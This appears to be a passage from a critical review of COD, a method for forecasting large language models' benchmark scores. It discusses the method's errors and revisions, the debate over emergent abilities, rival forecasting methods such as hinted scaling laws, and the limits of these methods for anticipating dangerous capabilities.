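COD was less accurate on a model with a different architecture. In the preprint, Xu and colleagues wrote that they expected similar results on mixture-of-experts models. When they tested one for the published version, the mean error over seven benchmarks was 3.11 points, twice that of the main experiment. Three of the errors were above 5 points, which makes those forecasts invalid by the researchers' own standard.

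The largest error was 8.11 points, slightly worse than the 7.86 points from a curve fitted directly to the scores. This is a serious weakness for a method meant to limit its largest error. Developers widely use mixture-of-experts models because they are cheaper to train and run, as the preprint notes. A single test can't show whether the architecture caused the problem or whether the main experiment was unusually favourable.

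### The change from 1.36 to 1.55

The preprint and the ICLR paper give different average errors for the same experiment. Xu and colleagues posted the preprint on 24 February 2025 and revised it on 23 May and 11 October. Its abstract still gave 1.36% in October, but the eight errors in its results average 1.63 points. The ICLR abstract gives 1.55%, which agrees with the errors in the published results, so that is the figure to use.

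The 1.63 comes from the preprint's quartic mapping with the in-house anchor, and the 1.55 from the spline with Qwen2-72B. The averages are close, but the error on BBH fell from 1.77 to 0.47 points, while the error on DROP rose from 0.23 to 1.05. Since modest changes to the method can shift a single benchmark's error by about a point, a difference of that size between two methods on one benchmark means very little.

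Xu and colleagues also made these changes when they already knew the target's scores. There is no evidence that they chose the spline to improve the result, and the average hardly changed. But an error measured after such revisions is weaker evidence than the error of a forecast made beforehand. OpenAI registered its forecast for GPT-4 before training ended, and Xu and colleagues do not report doing the same.

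### Repeating the experiment elsewhere

The main result depends on one target model. The eight forecast errors all come from the same training run and the same small models, so they are not independent. If that run had gone unusually well or badly, several forecasts could have missed in the same direction. COD is also less suited to much smaller targets, of around 10 billion parameters.

Xu and colleagues list seven settings that a team must choose to use COD: the minimum cluster size, a bandwidth for the clustering, the maximum distance within a cluster, the limits on a, b and c, and an error threshold for the mapping. They accept that this many settings could make COD harder to apply to new cases. Teams could skip the three clustering settings by reusing ByteDance's clusters, but they would need to know which questions ByteDance put in each one.

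Choosing an anchor is harder for developers at the frontier. A company that expects its next model to outperform every existing one has no anchor at the right level. It would have to use a weaker model and rely on the mapping curve between that model's score and 100%, where there is again no data to fit the curve to. ByteDance's experiment did not test this case, since Qwen2-72B's scores were within 6 points of the target's on every benchmark.

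The results are hard for outsiders to check because ByteDance used its own training data and evaluation code, and the paper provides pseudocode for the clustering but no link to a working program. No independent replication appears to have been published. By contrast, Krajewski and colleagues released the losses and benchmark results of their models, which have up to 17 billion parameters, so other researchers can test a forecasting formula on this data without training models.

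## What the method shows about emergent abilities and predictability

COD does not predict new abilities, though the paper's introduction could easily give the impression that it does. Xu and colleagues write there that COD "effectively resolves the challenges posed by emergent and heterogeneous behaviors", but in the appendix they write that, for questions no small model solves, "we cannot estimate when emergence will occur".

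A developer might want to forecast a large model's average benchmark score, its score on questions where small models are already improving, or the point at which models first succeed at something all smaller ones fail at. COD's results are good evidence that developers can sometimes forecast the average. They are also evidence that developers can forecast scores on questions where small models are already improving, since the forecasts for the predictable subsets missed by only 1.08 points on average. That error was measured on each subset as a whole, so errors on individual clusters may have cancelled out.

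COD removes the unsolved questions before clustering, so the results are not evidence about first successes. Those questions still count towards the full score, which COD estimates using the mapping and the anchor model, Qwen2-72B. This model is about as capable as the target, so its results already show how many of the hardest questions a model of that level solves.

If every small model scores at chance on Word in Context, every cluster's curve is flat and no cluster passes COD's tests. The predictable subset is then empty, so COD has nothing to extrapolate.

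### Are the jumps real?

Researchers disagree about whether abilities really appear suddenly. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that the jumps may be a "mirage" caused by the choice of metric. They claim that "nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce seemingly emergent abilities", while linear or continuous metrics show smooth, predictable change (quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, 2025).

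As an invented example, suppose an answer is ten tokens long and a model scores only if it gets all ten right.

| Probability of getting each token right | Probability of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 34.9% |

The first column rises in equal steps, while the second barely changes at first and then rises sharply. COD's curve similarly converts a smoothly falling answer loss into a score that can rise steeply.

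*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* tests this argument on two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and C-Eval. The researchers replaced accuracy with two continuous measures: the probability of the correct option, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between a model's probabilities and the right answer. Both measures still improved markedly once the training loss fell below a certain threshold.

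In *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo used a continuous metric, a variant of the Brier score, and found that the sudden jump in performance disappeared on a Persian question-answering test but remained on MMLU and on arithmetic. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also concludes that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but not all. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

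The choice of metric explains some jumps in scores, but probably not all of them. Even where it does, a smooth hidden measure helps forecasters only if they can reliably convert it into the score people care about.

That conversion is especially hard for multiple-choice tests scored by comparing the probabilities of the options. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces the problem to the probabilities that models give the wrong options. Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 2% and each wrong one 1%, so it gets the question right. If a larger model gives the correct option 4% but one wrong option 5%, it gets the question wrong, even though its answer loss is lower (3.2 rather than 3.9).

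A forecaster therefore has to predict the probabilities of particular wrong answers as well. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that scaling laws for these probabilities might be achievable. COD leaves out tests scored this way, so its results don't show that these probabilities can be predicted.

### When easy and hard questions move in opposite directions

Wu and Lo attribute some of the jumps to opposite trends on easy and hard questions. When they tested 56 models on MMLU's 14,042 questions, performance on the hardest questions first fell as models grew and later rose. Performance on the easiest questions rose, fell and then rose again. This second rise began at about the point where overall accuracy began to rise sharply.

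One of the hard questions asks where heat "doesn't flow" according to the second law of thermodynamics. Smaller models gave an average probability of 29% to the option that would be right without the "doesn't", and 18% to the correct one. Wu and Lo suggest that models first learn to answer the simpler question without the negation, which temporarily makes them worse at the negated one.

Their forecasting method, Slice-and-Sandwich, uses only models below the threshold where accuracy takes off:

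1. Rank the questions by how well these models do on them, and split the ranking into three equal groups.
2. Fit a fifth-degree polynomial to the scores on the easy group and a quadratic to those on the hard group.
3. Extend both curves past the threshold and average them.
4. Convert the result into accuracy with a straight line fitted to the same models.

On MMLU, this method forecast the coming rise, which a single S-shaped curve failed to predict. On arithmetic, the single curve did reasonably well but missed the acceleration.

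Like COD, Slice-and-Sandwich sorts questions by difficulty, extrapolates each group separately and converts the result. But it treats a falling score as useful information, whereas COD drops any cluster that doesn't improve with model size. It also tries to forecast from models that all lie below the threshold, which COD's experiment did not do.

I put less weight on Slice-and-Sandwich's forecasts than on the trends behind them. Wu and Lo located each threshold by hand and chose the polynomials to suit shapes they had already observed. A developer with only the smaller models would not know where the threshold was. The method also applies only to multiple-choice tests, and the forecasts cover only three datasets.

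The mix of questions in a benchmark can also hide progress. In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) estimated the difficulty of the questions in 25 benchmarks on a scale from 0 to 1. If a model improves only within a range of difficulty where the benchmark has no questions, its score may not change, no matter how often the test is repeated. Conversely, if many questions have nearly the same difficulty, the score can presumably jump when models reach that level. A plateau or a jump may therefore reflect the benchmark's mix of questions.

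### Can one curve fit a whole benchmark?

COD's premise is that a single curve usually can't describe a whole benchmark. Results from Lourie and colleagues seem to support this. As loss fell, performance on 28 of the 46 tasks they re-examined either got worse, changed direction, was very noisy, showed no trend or improved suddenly.

Krajewski and colleagues seem to contradict it. They describe each benchmark with

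−log(Q) = A/C^α

where Q is accuracy, C is training compute, and A and α are fitted constants. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescale accuracy so that chance becomes zero. This is the same curve that COD fits to each cluster, except that the guessing rate is measured beforehand and the ceiling is always 100%. The disagreement is about whether a benchmark needs one such curve or many.

The two studies differ in ways that explain much of the conflict:

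| | Lourie and colleagues | Krajewski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point of the forecast | Loss on a validation text | Training compute |
| Models | Existing models trained on several datasets | Their own models, trained with one recipe |
| Shape that counts as regular | A straight line after a simple transformation | An S-shaped curve |
| Results near chance | Included | Left out of the fit if less than 5 points above chance |

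A breakthrough that Lourie and colleagues classify as irregular could fit Krajewski and colleagues' S-shaped curve quite well. The choice of validation text also matters, since on CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, it determined which of two training datasets appeared to give better results at the same loss.

Krajewski and colleagues' success also has limits. Their forecasts missed by 0.5 points on SciQ, a set of science questions, but by 5.6 on GSM8K. When they trained models only on C4, a collection of web text, performance on code and mathematics stayed at chance. They also report that extrapolation becomes reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differs between tasks.

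COD's premise is therefore too strong as a general claim. One curve can be enough when the recipe is fixed, the models already score above chance, and the target model is not much larger. COD extrapolated about four times as far, which strengthens the case for separate curves. However, its advantage over a single curve was small when neither method used an anchor.

### Newer methods

Three methods published in 2026 approach the problem differently.

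*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* trains a neural network with only 19.5 million parameters on the histories of 144 training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters. The network forecasts a new model's accuracy over the last 80% of training from its accuracy over the first 20% and the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 tokens of text.

The network predicted more accurately than logistic curves, even though the curves were given the model's true future loss. It also gives a range for each forecast, which COD's published forecasts lack, and its 80% ranges contained the actual result 77.6% of the time. But the network needs data from the first fifth of the expensive run, so it can help a developer decide whether to continue the run, but not whether to start it. Its creators tested it only on classification tasks.

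Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, borrow a technique from human exams that gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty z:

P(correct) = σ(d(θ − z)), with θ = a·log(C) + b

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability, and d measures how sharply the question separates weak models from strong ones. Once the researchers have estimated the questions' difficulties from earlier models' results, they can estimate a new model's ability from 50 questions per benchmark. They used 6,612 checkpoints and 37,682 questions from ten benchmarks.

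The main test of the other method was whether it could predict which of two training datasets would produce a better 1-billion-parameter model. It matched or beat the usual approach on seven benchmarks but found no useful trend on the other three, whose questions were too similar in difficulty. COD requires far more testing, but it allows for more variety in how performance on different questions changes as models grow. Neither method can place a question by difficulty if the results from earlier models give no information about it.

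van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, deal with this problem most directly. They make questions easier until small models start to succeed, by showing the model the first part of a worked solution, showing it a solution with some words hidden, or blending its predictions with those of a stronger "teacher" model. They then fit one formula to all the results. In simplified form it is

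score = σ(β₁·log₁₀(C) + β₂·H + β₃)

where H is the amount of help and the three β's are fitted constants. To forecast a large model's score on the original benchmark, they set H to zero.

The following invented example has β₁ = 1.5, β₂ = 6 and β₃ = −36.

| Training compute (FLOPs) | No hint (H = 0) | Half the solution (H = 0.5) | Whole solution (H = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 0.06% | 1.1% | 18.2% |
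| 10²⁰ | 0.25% | 4.7% | 50.0% |
| 10²³ | 18.2% | 81.8% | 98.9% |

Without hints, the two smaller models' scores are almost indistinguishable from zero. With the whole solution as a hint, their scores clearly differ, and the gap shows how much a tenfold increase in compute improves performance. The results at different hint levels show how much the hints raise scores, so the formula can subtract that effect.

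For their main experiment, van Adrichem and colleagues used Delphi, a public series of models trained with 3×10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOPs. Below 10²² FLOPs, the models solved at most about 2% of GSM8K without help. The researchers forecast the largest model's score of 25.9% to within 3 points, using only models trained with up to 10²⁰ FLOPs and a teacher that could see the solutions. The forecast from a standard curve was 13 points too low. Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

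COD discards this kind of question. A question with a pass rate of zero on all eight small models might have an informative difficulty vector if the models received hints. Combining the two methods seems worth trying, though van Adrichem and colleagues did not test this.

The forecasts depend on a lot of preparation. With only one training run for most amounts of compute, the average error over nine forecasts was 10.2 points. It fell to 3.3 after the team trained more models with different random seeds. The method also requires worked solutions or a suitable teacher, and it assumes that help and compute trade off in the same way at every scale.

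The published errors of these methods don't give a fair ranking. Some benchmarks are easier to forecast than others. In the tests of *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, always guessing the average accuracy of past models was off by only 3.9 points on MMLU. Hinted scaling laws extrapolated across a thousandfold gap in compute from scores near zero, while COD extrapolated across a 27-fold gap from models that could already answer many of the questions. A fair comparison would need the same models, questions and target.

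### Forecasting dangerous abilities

van Adrichem and colleagues suggest that better forecasts could help safety teams anticipate when larger models will acquire dangerous capabilities. COD is poorly suited to this. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, ten of which require a dangerous skill. If a model goes from solving none of those ten to solving all of them, its score rises by one point, which is less than COD's average error. A forecast of the average could be excellent and still miss the change entirely.

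Xu and colleagues tested only base models, without instruction tuning, so their forecasts don't cover gains from reinforcement learning, access to tools or longer reasoning. They acknowledge that training models to reason for longer can greatly improve results in mathematics and coding. A low forecast for a base model is therefore weak evidence that the finished system built on it will lack an ability.

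Cost is another obstacle. COD needs enough questions to form stable clusters and a hundred attempts at each question. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that a single attempt at the UK AI Security Institute's test of autonomous hacking costs $3,000 to $5,000 with a frontier model. Small models are cheaper to run, but testing an anchor model repeatedly on tasks like this would be very expensive.

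Hints could reduce the number of attempts needed on a long task by replaying part of a successful attempt and letting the model finish it. Van Adrichem and colleagues have not tried this on safety tests, and their main comparison leaves out cases where every model in a family scores zero, because they consider those trivial to predict. These cases matter to a safety team because they would show how often the method raises a false alarm. The approach also needs a successful attempt to replay, and there may not be one for an ability that no model has yet shown.
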